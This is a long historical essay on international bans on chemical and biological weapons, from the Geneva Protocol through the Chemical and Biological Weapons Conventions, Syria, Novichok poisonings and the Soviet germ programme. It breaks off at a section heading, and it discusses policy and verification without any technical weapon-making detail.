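A ban on stockpiles would hardly have prevented the chlorine attack at Ypres. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and the German military had suggested using by-products of explosives manufacture as weapons only seven months earlier, in September 1914. The chemist Fritz Haber, whose work had just made artificial fertiliser possible, proposed the attack and supervised the science. By the end of the war, about 1,000 scientists in Germany were working on gas, and France and Britain had put aside their own scruples and joined the arms race.

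### A promise not to strike first

The first ban on possessing chemical weapons came in 1919 and applied to the defeated countries of the First World War but not to the victors. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to possess, manufacture or import them, and a similar treaty bound Hungary.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode the experts who wanted to treat gas like any other weapon and pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Price and Tannenwald think the other delegates agreed because the ban seemed familiar and unimportant. It repeated earlier promises, which the war had shown to be weak, and it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines, but diplomats reused its wording on gas three years later.

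They did so at a conference on the arms trade, as Zanders recounts. In May 1925 the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they could then neither make gas nor buy it, while stronger neighbours went on producing it. There was also no good way to tell gas meant for war from the same gas meant for a factory. An Italian general, Alberto de Marinis, argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a promise by everyone not to use gas. The delegates came to agree, and on 17 June they signed the one-page Geneva Protocol. Zanders believes the debate had already made clear that only a ban on development and production could remove the threat for everyone, but the conference had no mandate to negotiate one.

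Many governments narrowed their promise when they ratified the Protocol. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, France set the pattern in 1926. France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would stop binding it towards any enemy that broke the rules or whose allies did. The Soviet Union made the same two reservations in 1928, and Britain did in 1930. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify for fifty years, and then reserved a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

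These reservations turned a ban on use into a promise not to use gas first. They also gave every army an acceptable reason to stockpile gas, because a government can't retaliate in kind without it. The Protocol had no inspectors to judge whether a stockpile was larger than retaliation required.

### Large stocks and little use

In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader, who was working on pesticides, developed the first nerve agent, tabun. The rules required him to notify the military authorities, who took a keen interest. Schrader then discovered sarin, which was even more toxic. According to the University of Bristol's *A Brief History of Nerve Agents*, Germany produced more than 10,000 tonnes of tabun in the second half of the Second World War.

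None of this broke the Geneva Protocol. Versailles had forbidden Germany to manufacture chemical weapons, but Hitler openly rejected that treaty's military clauses in 1935. Germany began building the tabun factory in 1939 and needed more than two years to start production. The factory was dangerous whether or not anyone used tabun in war. The University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas* reports that at least ten workers died while it was operating.

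The Allies had no nerve agents, but they had plenty of older gases. The United States alone made well over 100,000 tonnes during the war. Yet the armies in Europe did not fight each other with gas as they had in 1915–18. Japan did use it in China, as Italy had in Ethiopia in 1935–36.

After 1945 the Allies seized much of the German stock, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then developed their own nerve agents. For most of the century, the major powers followed the norm against first use fairly well in wars with each other, but that norm did very little to slow development.

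### Why armies held back

The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote a book on the chemical weapons taboo, doubts that people came to see gas as uniquely bad because of anything about gas itself. It was easier to defend against than the other new offensive weapons of its time, and some weapons that people accept as conventional can do more damage. He instead attributes the taboo to a series of historical accidents.

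The casual ban in the Hague declaration of 1899 and a publicity campaign after the First World War both helped bring about the later bans on gas. In the campaign, chemical companies in Britain and America exaggerated the danger of gas because they wanted tariffs, and gas-warfare departments did the same because they wanted to avoid closure. Campaigners against gas were telling the same frightening stories, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the result was a new push to ban it. Diplomats at Washington and Geneva could then present each ban as a restatement of the previous one. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the diplomats would have reached agreement without the Hague declaration to point back to.

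On this account, non-use then reinforced itself. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a broadcast interview, Price says he thinks people never got used to pictures of gassed civilians as they did to pictures of bombed ones. Even governments that broke the norm reinforced it by hiding what they had done. In the 1920s, Senator David Reed could still argue in the US Senate that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. When Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, it did not admit doing so until the last year of the war, and then claimed self-defence while saying that it supported the general rule.

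Price also notes that Europeans thought of the ban as a mark of civilised nations, which made it harder for them to gas each other but easier to excuse gassing people they regarded as uncivilised. Italy defended its gas attacks on Ethiopia in roughly those terms.

Low utility is a rival explanation for why armies gave up gas, but it can't be the whole reason. Although gas depends on the wind and is a burden to transport, military staffs never agreed that it was of little use, and they often rated it highly.

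Fear of retaliation is a stronger explanation. Both sides in the Second World War warned that they would answer gas with gas. The Germans assumed that the Allies had nerve agents because the underlying science was common knowledge, so they may have held back partly from fear of a weapon the Allies did not have. Italy, Japan and Iraq had little reason to expect a reply in kind when they attacked with gas. Those cases fit Price's point about civilised and uncivilised nations, but they also fit an explanation based on deterrence alone.

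Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific. Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation there. Germany might have retaliated in Europe on Japan's behalf until it surrendered in May 1945, but American troops were still fighting on Okinawa in June. Historians often add that armies were unprepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of preparation also needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Their reply is more convincing for the years before the war than for 1944, when stocks of gas were enormous.

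Price may also overstate the role of accident. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (van Courtland Moon, 2008) traces the disgust to a much older taboo on poison, which soldiers associated with treachery and killing unseen. That taboo would help explain why a ban nobody took seriously in 1899 was so easy to revive.

### The 1993 Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Under Article I, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. This rules out using them in retaliation, a right many governments had reserved in the 1920s. Each party also promises not to make military preparations to use chemical weapons or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids, and to destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories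 it has.

The Convention defines chemical weapons using the general purpose criterion, which Zanders traces to the League of Nations' technical committees. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A list of banned substances could not include chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres, because cities need it to purify water. Chemists could also evade a list by inventing substances that were not on it.

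The same drum of chlorine can therefore be lawful at a waterworks and a chemical weapon in an army helicopter. The quantity test matters because governments can easily lie about their intentions. A government that says it is testing gas masks can justify holding a small amount of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full of it.

Law enforcement was the hardest purpose to define. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 100 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. In 2021 the parties voted that spraying such chemicals is not legitimate law enforcement. Police may still use tear gas, but it is banned as a method of warfare.

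Alongside the criterion, the Convention has lists, called schedules, of chemicals for inspectors to watch. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or ingredients for weapons, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Governments must declare their weapons, their old weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts.

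The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks these declarations. Its inspectors watched the destruction of stocks and still visit chemical plants. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No government had demanded one by July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007. The stocks had totalled about 72,000 tonnes, including roughly 40,000 declared by Russia and 28,000 by the United States.

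Development is much harder to check than stockpiles or production. Inspectors can count shells and measure a factory's output, but development can take place in an ordinary laboratory with amounts too small for military use. The Convention doesn't define development, and it lists research as a permitted purpose, so the boundary between research and development again depends on what the chemists intend.

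### What had changed since 1925

In the 1920s, officials thought a ban on manufacturing chemical weapons was impossible. The general purpose criterion partly solved this problem by letting governments ban work on weapons without banning the chemicals themselves. By 1993, the treaty on biological weapons already used this criterion. Negotiators had separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970, as the easier of the two to ban.

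The treaty also needed verification. For decades the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, but in 1987 it accepted challenge inspections. Chemical companies, which might have fought the treaty to protect their trade secrets, helped work out inspection rules they could accept.

Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran and on its own Kurdish population made a ban on developing the weapons more urgent. Governments did little during the attacks, but in January 1989 they met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as the world's delayed response to Iraq. The large powers also had a selfish motive, since they could rely on other weapons and had more to lose than to gain if every regional rival acquired gas.

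The older norm against use probably helped by making the stockpiles less valuable. If a state may use gas only in retaliation for a gas attack, it needs its stockpile only as long as others have theirs. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stockpiles, and the following year the United States offered to give up even its right to retaliate with gas once the treaty took effect. Nuclear weapons are different because governments also use them to deter conventional attacks.

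Price and Tannenwald report that several Arab states would not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal. These states defended possession but did not claim that anyone should be free to use gas. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan still have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

### Syria: chlorine again

Syria had not joined the Convention by August 2013, when a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed about 1,400 people, by the count Price gives. Its government joined within weeks under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction.

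That autumn, Price argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, outside governments were outraged, and nobody rushed to copy the attack. Critics such as the political scientist John Mueller asked why gas should matter more than rifles, when conventional weapons had already killed about 100,000 Syrians. Price agreed that death by gas is not necessarily worse, but he replied that no country had been considering intervention before the gas attack, so the taboo had led countries to consider it when the other deaths had not.

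His optimism now looks premature. International investigators found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed dozens of people, which suggests that it had kept or remade some of what it promised to destroy. Another attack, in the town of Douma in April 2018, killed at least 70 people, according to Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare*. Syria and Russia denied responsibility, but in 2023 the OPCW concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine. Removing Syria's declared stock could not have prevented this attack, because chlorine has many peaceful uses. The general purpose criterion made the cylinders illegal, but inspectors could not have found them by looking for a banned substance.

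Syria did face penalties, but they came slowly. The United States launched missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 promised to help find and destroy whatever remained of Syria's chemical weapons.

### Novichok and Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but the nerve agent later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

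The Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time. The general purpose criterion still made them illegal as weapons, but Russia had never declared them, so inspectors had nothing to verify. In 2019 the parties added them to Schedule 1, their first addition to the schedules. The next year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden and experts from the OPCW found a Novichok agent, according to Komersant's *The United Kingdom has imposed new sanctions against seven Russians*.

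The chemical confirmed in Ukraine is milder. In reports from November 2024 onwards, the OPCW confirmed that samples Ukraine had collected near the front line contained a tear gas, but it did not say who had used it. Ukraine and its allies accuse Russia of routinely using tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches, and of also using a more dangerous choking agent. Russia denies this. Before the Convention, SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), a study by a Swedish peace research institute, listed the use of tear gas in war among the weaknesses of the existing constraints. American forces were using it in Vietnam at the time. The Convention later banned its use in war, but soldiers can still get it easily because every police force may own it.

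### Sanctions on the people who make the weapons

On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russians and two research institutes for work on Novichok agents and on epibatidine, a toxin that it says killed Navalny in prison in 2024. The UK government's announcement, *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*, describes the targets as people and bodies involved in research, development and production. The seven people are institute directors, heads of research departments and a chief scientist, and none is listed for carrying out a poisoning. Britain singled out one director for co-writing a paper on tests of epibatidine that focused on its toxicity, and two other men for research on Novichok agents.

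The British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026) sets out the penalties. Britain froze any assets the seven hold there, banned them from entering the country and disqualified them from acting as company directors. The institutes face the same measures apart from the travel ban. The legal threshold is low, since the minister needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement in prohibited activity. The notice gives each person's post and a standard statement about chemical weapons, but not the evidence behind it.

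That evidence matters because one of the institutes specialises in military medicine. To treat poisoned soldiers, doctors also have to study how poisons work, and the Convention allows them to. Britain may well have intelligence showing that this institute went further, but an outsider cannot tell from the published grounds.

Scientists at Russian state institutes probably have little money in London, so the main penalty is the disgrace of being listed. Being listed might also make foreign colleagues less willing to work with them. The European Union had already taken a similar step, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News (*UK sanctions Russians it says developed chemical weapons*, 2026). It is not known whether these measures have discouraged any Russian chemists.

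Britain had used the same power before. In October 2020, two months after Navalny's first poisoning, it sanctioned another institute in this network. Kyiv Independent's *UK sanctions Russian officials and lab over chemical weapons use in Ukraine* describes another round of sanctions, which targeted a laboratory as well as military commanders. Each time, Britain penalized developers after reports that someone had used the weapons.

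## The Biological Weapons Convention: development forbidden, research left open

In 1972 governments agreed to ban the development of biological weapons, 21 years before they did the same for chemical weapons. Biological weapons spread disease with living organisms such as bacteria and viruses. The 1972 treaty also covers toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. Until then the only general rule was the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all worked on biological weapons between the 1920s and the 1940s. The treaty became possible partly because the United States decided to give up biological weapons it already had.

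### Nixon's renunciation

By the late 1960s the US Army could develop, test and produce biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah, and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. Some agents killed people, some made them temporarily ill, and others destroyed wheat or rice. The agents deteriorated in storage, so the army replaced them every year. Officially, the lethal agents were meant to deter a biological attack or retaliate against one, but the United States reserved the option of using the milder agents and the crop diseases first.

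In 1969 the U.S. defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes, and the National Security Council began one that May. Document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes. In October, officials reviewing the draft report met and asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally and destroy its stocks. He extended this to toxins in February 1970.

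Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, says the precise reasons for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons are obscure, but several considerations favored it. The weapons were of doubtful military value. Kissinger, his national security adviser, stressed that they were too unpredictable to be much use for retaliation or deterrence, which left a first strike as their main use. A president who didn't plan such a strike lost little by giving them up, and Nixon still had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter biological attacks on Americans.

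Proliferation gave the United States a reason to want every other country to give up biological weapons too. They cost far less than nuclear weapons, so they could make poor countries dangerous to rich ones. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power by eroding the advantage the country got from its nuclear and conventional forces.

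There was also public pressure, mostly over chemicals. People objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, to the transport of chemical weapons across the country, and to open-air testing, especially after a major nerve gas accident at Dugway. Thousands of scientists signed a petition to President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million requested for offensive chemical and biological research. Wright suggests that Nixon's decision was partly a compromise in which he gave up the weapons with the least military value and kept the tear gas and herbicides that had angered many of the critics. Disgust at germ warfare probably made the decision popular, but there is less evidence that it led Nixon to make it.

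Nixon allowed research to continue. His order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, confined the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. It added that this "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents if scientists needed it to work out what defences were required. Wright points out that under this rule, whether research is permissible depends on its motive rather than its product.

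The study behind the decision tried to distinguish defensive programmes from offensive ones. A defensive programme would emphasise basic research on all aspects of biological warfare, along with warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive one would emphasise mass production and turning agents into weapons. But the study conceded that even a purely defensive programme would require some offensive work. Later official statements implied a more complete break with offensive work. In 2002 the Pentagon told the press that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research" in November 1969, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*.

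### From the British draft to the final text

Britain had sought to extend the Geneva Protocol since 1967. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, draws on John Walker's study of British disarmament policy to explain why Britain settled on biological weapons alone. Chemical disarmament would have needed intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. The United States also refused to accept that tear gas counted as chemical warfare. A separate treaty on biological weapons avoided both disputes, though several senior British officials had serious misgivings about a ban without verification.

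Britain's working paper of August 1968 sought to address that weakness by making research more open to inspection. It proposed banning research aimed at producing biological weapons and giving civil health authorities access to any work that might arouse suspicion. International investigators would be able to examine the work on request, and the public could scrutinise it as far as national security and trade secrets allowed.

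The minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969 (reproduced in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections*, 2019). The negotiations made little progress for nearly two years because the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and submitted its own draft on biological weapons. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped persuade it. The final text comes directly from the Soviet draft, as the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that November (Hansard, 1971). The United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical versions on 5 August, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December by 110 votes to none.

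| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Forbidden "in any circumstances" | No article forbids it by name |
| Research | Forbidden if "aimed at production" of weapons | Not mentioned |
| Development | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Production and acquisition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Possession | Parties must destroy stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes | The same, with an explicit ban on stockpiling and retaining |
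| Agents covered | Microbes and other biological agents | The same, plus toxins |
| Accepted reasons for holding them | "Prophylactic or other purposes", if peaceful | "Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
| Complaints about use | The UN Secretary-General investigates | A party complains to the Security Council, which may investigate |
| Complaints about other breaches | The Security Council may ask for an investigation | The same procedure as for use |
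| Chemical weapons | Parties will negotiate stronger limits on use | Parties will negotiate a complete ban |

Some of these changes made the treaty stricter. In April 1970 Sweden proposed adding toxins, and NZPA-Reuter's *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported that Britain accepted an American amendment to add them in July. The British draft had never mentioned development, but it became the first act forbidden in Article I.

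Replacing "research aimed at production" with "development" was a smaller change than it looks, because research aimed at producing a weapon is close to what most people would call developing one. But the final text no longer says that research can be illegal. It also adds "protective" to the accepted reasons for holding dangerous organisms, and doesn't define a peaceful purpose. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, reads the permitted purposes as covering vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and filters, and notes that the treaty doesn't ban research into defences.

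Britain's revised draft of August 1970 still contained the research clause. It disappeared over the following year, while Soviet and American diplomats were writing the text that governments eventually accepted. One likely reason is that Nixon's order allowed offensive studies, and a ban on research aimed at production would have invited disputes over them. Research is also the hardest stage to check, and the treaty would have no inspectors. Britain treated other losses as more important. When Godber described the main difference between the two drafts to Parliament, he named the ban on use and the procedure for investigating violations, and did not mention research.

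The political scientist Nicholas Sims later proposed reviving the British wording. According to the University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), he suggested that the parties declare research and development so closely related that a ban on one must constrain the other. He admitted that nobody could say exactly when a line of research would become illegal, but argued that the change would shift the burden of proof to the researcher. He had hoped the 2001–02 review conference would issue such a declaration, but it ended without issuing any.

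The missing ban on use was easier to fix. The British draft would have ended the right to retaliate that many governments had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. The convention largely does the same indirectly, because a state can't lawfully retaliate with weapons it may never make or keep. Article I also bans equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", which would make little sense if use were allowed. In 1996 the parties stated that use is effectively a violation of the convention, and they repeated this at the 2006 and 2011 review conferences. Various states have also withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol.

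Review conferences have kept Article I up to date in a similar way. In 1980 the parties found it broad enough to cover recent science. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had told them that genetic engineering was unlikely to give anyone a compelling new reason to build biological weapons. By 1986 Britain thought the potential was greater than it had seemed, and the parties declared that the article applied to genetic engineering and artificially made toxins. In 1991 they came closer to ruling on a type of experiment, though its legality still depended on its purpose. They declared that releasing harmful pathogens in the open air is inconsistent with Article I if it has no peaceful justification.

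### One experiment, two purposes

Suppose scientists at a government laboratory want to know how long a dangerous bacterium survives in the air. They release a little of it inside a sealed chamber, take samples over several hours and count the living cells. The health ministry has asked for the study to learn how long to keep people out of a contaminated building. In another country, scientists run the same experiment for an army that wants to know whether the bacterium would survive being sprayed over a city.

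Both teams might use the same equipment and get the same results. Article I does not mention experiments, so the legality of the work depends on why the state holds the bacteria. The first government has a protective reason to keep them, but the second has no peaceful reason, so it breaks the convention by keeping them and is probably also developing a weapon. The general purpose criterion applies here as it does to chlorine, but quantity is weaker evidence of purpose because bacteria multiply, and a sample small enough for research can later supply a large stock.

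A visiting scientist would have trouble telling the two laboratories apart. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* recounts a 1970 study for SIPRI, which concluded that an observer could perhaps distinguish offensive from defensive research, but that the judgement depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. That reasoning is circular, as the study's author later acknowledged. An observer who believes that a country wants biological weapons will see the chamber experiment as evidence that it does.

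In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated defensive from offensive research, and that this invited abuse. A Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult or impossible to write. Intelligence agencies have tried to find outward signs instead. A Russian list from 1993 included large fermenters, more vaccine than a country needs in peacetime, and troops training to use biological weapons. A US military intelligence list from the same year compared 40 features of weapons plants and legitimate factories, such as the location of air filters and the treatment of waste. These signs could help inspectors recognise a large programme but would hardly help with a single experiment in one room.

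Defensive work can also go well beyond the chamber. The United States has produced small quantities of anthrax since 1969, and considers it permissible to build an individual munition to test defences against it. Someone could defend each of these as protective. But if a country may study offensive techniques, make a little of the agent and build one munition, only mass production and stockpiling clearly reveal a hostile purpose, and by then the development that the treaty forbids has already happened.

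A government can make its work less suspicious by publishing it and letting foreign scientists visit. But even an honest government may not want to reveal which diseases it is badly prepared for, and to outsiders this secrecy looks much like secrecy about a weapon.

### Does the taboo protect the wrong thing?

McCauley and Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, argue that this arrangement is dangerous. They draw on Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who held in 1961 that arms control should reduce the risk of war by limiting the weapons most likely to provoke an attack. On this view, governments should focus on capabilities, because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. McCauley and Payne think governments have instead strengthened the taboo on using biological weapons while their efforts to limit capabilities have stalled, so states can keep laboratories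 that look threatening to their neighbours.

The taboo may then make matters worse, because people who find biological attack abhorrent become more afraid of a rival who might be preparing one. Deterrence is less reassuring than it is with nuclear weapons, since an attacker may be hard to identify. McCauley and Payne fear that governments will therefore attack suspected programmes before anyone has used a weapon. In their view, the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how leaders can use such suspicions to justify a war.

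McCauley and Payne also point to the anthrax attacks in the United States in the autumn of 2001, which the FBI concluded were the work of one person. They take this to show that scientists in defensive programmes can produce deadly weapons. A programme could thus be defensive in law and still give one of its own employees the means of attack.

The convention forbids developing and possessing biological weapons, so it isn't quite right to describe the biological norm as a taboo on use alone. The objection is that nobody checks compliance, and an unchecked ban on capabilities may have little effect. McCauley and Payne want to keep the taboo but add inspections and bring it closer to the rules on chemical weapons.

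One reply is that a norm about purpose still affects what governments will admit to and pay for. Before 1969 the US Army had a factory for biological weapons and plans for using them. Between May 1971 and May 1972 the Defense Department destroyed its stocks of agents for use against people, including 220 pounds of dried anthrax bacteria. It also cut the annual budget for biological research from $20 million to $10 million and moved much of the work to the army's medical command. Once the convention took effect in 1975, any party that wanted biological weapons had to pursue them secretly and illegally. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit scientists and train troops, and a government can't openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. No government now claims a right to biological weapons, though several publicly defend their nuclear arsenals.

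The timing weakens this reply somewhat. Nixon made his decision before the convention existed, and largely for strategic reasons, so the cuts that followed can't be attributed to the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and still paid for a huge weapons programme in secret. The norm also places no limit on defensive spending. By 2010, McCauley and Payne described a vast American network of biodefence laboratories and warned that other countries were expanding theirs in response. The norm has made it much harder for a government to buy biological weapons openly, but has done little to limit the knowledge and equipment needed to make them.

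### A treaty without inspectors

The convention is only about half as long as a single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Tuzmukhamedov points out, and it has no system of verification. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Negotiators accepted these modest provisions because they thought effective verification was impossible. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and other relevant activities, and they later extended the exchanges to defensive programmes and vaccine plants. These exchanges are only a political commitment, and nobody inspects the sites to check what governments report.

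After the Cold War, governments tried to add verification to the convention. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible methods, and in 1994 they set up another group to draft a legally binding agreement. The draft protocol would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits, and it would have allowed inspectors to investigate suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

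American officials argued that the protocol was too weak to catch violators, yet intrusive enough to expose drug companies' trade secrets and weaken biodefence. Both objections could be true, since inspectors might learn a lot about an honest laboratory and still miss a hidden one. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States alone had tens of thousands of potentially relevant facilities and that almost any serious biological laboratory could do weapons work. Critics accused the United States of badly damaging efforts to build an effective treaty. Other governments had also taken positions in the 1990s that made agreement harder.

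The Stimson Center, an American research institute, brought together specialists from drug companies, defence contractors and weapons inspection, who thought the protocol allowed too few inspectors and too little time. They wanted teams to compare buildings with their blueprints, watch staff at work and take samples from air filters. These methods might well uncover a hidden production line, but they would be less useful for judging why a laboratory had run an experiment it freely admitted to.

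The talks remained deadlocked until 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its members have negotiated on seven subjects, including verification, national laws and help for countries that suffer an attack. The proposed package centres on two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote international cooperation. The group has been drafting a list of verification topics for future discussion, so the convention would still have no inspectors for now even if the negotiations succeeded. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought rapid progress unlikely, and expected an effective system to eventually need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons.

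By the end of the working group's ninth session, on 21 August 2026, the secretariat had highlighted 93.5 percent of the draft report in green, for agreed wording, or in yellow. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that only five working days of negotiation remained. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Transfer controls were among the hardest issues left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon. This dispute is partly about purpose, because the exporter has to judge what the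 buyer intends to do.

Meanwhile, the range of work that might need watching has grown. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, November 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks that involve AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a similar warning about AI in a video address to the working group on 7 December (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026).

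The group was meeting in Geneva that week for its last scheduled session, and its recommendations go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If the group fails, many governments may not want to pay for another four years of talks. Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events in August that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. He thought the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, since investigations of alleged attacks would fall within its remit, but the Protocol bans only use.

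## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a development ban broken in secret

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and, with Britain and the United States, was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text and receive other states' ratifications. It then ran by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a little over three months before the convention opened for signature. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

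NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Soviet programme began in 1928, the year the country joined the Geneva Protocol, which left it free to develop biological weapons. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, even announced in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind.

### Who worked on it and what they knew

Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the later programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. About 15,000 worked for a Ministry of Defence directorate that ran the military institutes and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. About 10,000 more worked on crop and livestock diseases under the Ministry of Agriculture. The Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences also contributed institutes. The largest group, roughly 30,000 people, worked for Biopreparat,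 which the government created in 1973 as an apparently civilian drug and microbiology enterprise. Many of these details come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the programme produced, though Western visitors later found plants with very large production capacity.

Biopreparat's cover story was partly true. Many of its sites made veterinary and medical products for sale at home and abroad, so a visitor would have seen a real business. At least seven or eight plants in the wider programme could start mass production within a year if leaders expected a major war. A country with plants like these doesn't need large stocks. In November 1986 Soviet leaders discussed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. That would have satisfied a ban on possession but left the programme largely intact.

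Most of the scientists knew very little about the programme. Recruits typically accepted jobs studying how bacteria or viruses cause disease, and wondered why they couldn't talk to colleagues in the next laboratory. The authorities told those they trusted more that the research was for defence against an aggressive American programme, and told only those at the next level of clearance that it was offensive. The defensive explanation matched the convention's exception for protective work and probably made the job easier to accept.

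Some scientists were disgusted by the work. Smithson tells of one who threw up within minutes of learning that the research belonged to a secret weapons programme. Many others objected privately but thought they could not safely resign. The KGB spied on them constantly, censors controlled the newspapers, and no law protected whistleblowers. So people inside the programme did feel the stigma against germ weapons, but they had almost no way to act on it.

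### Why Soviet leaders took the risk

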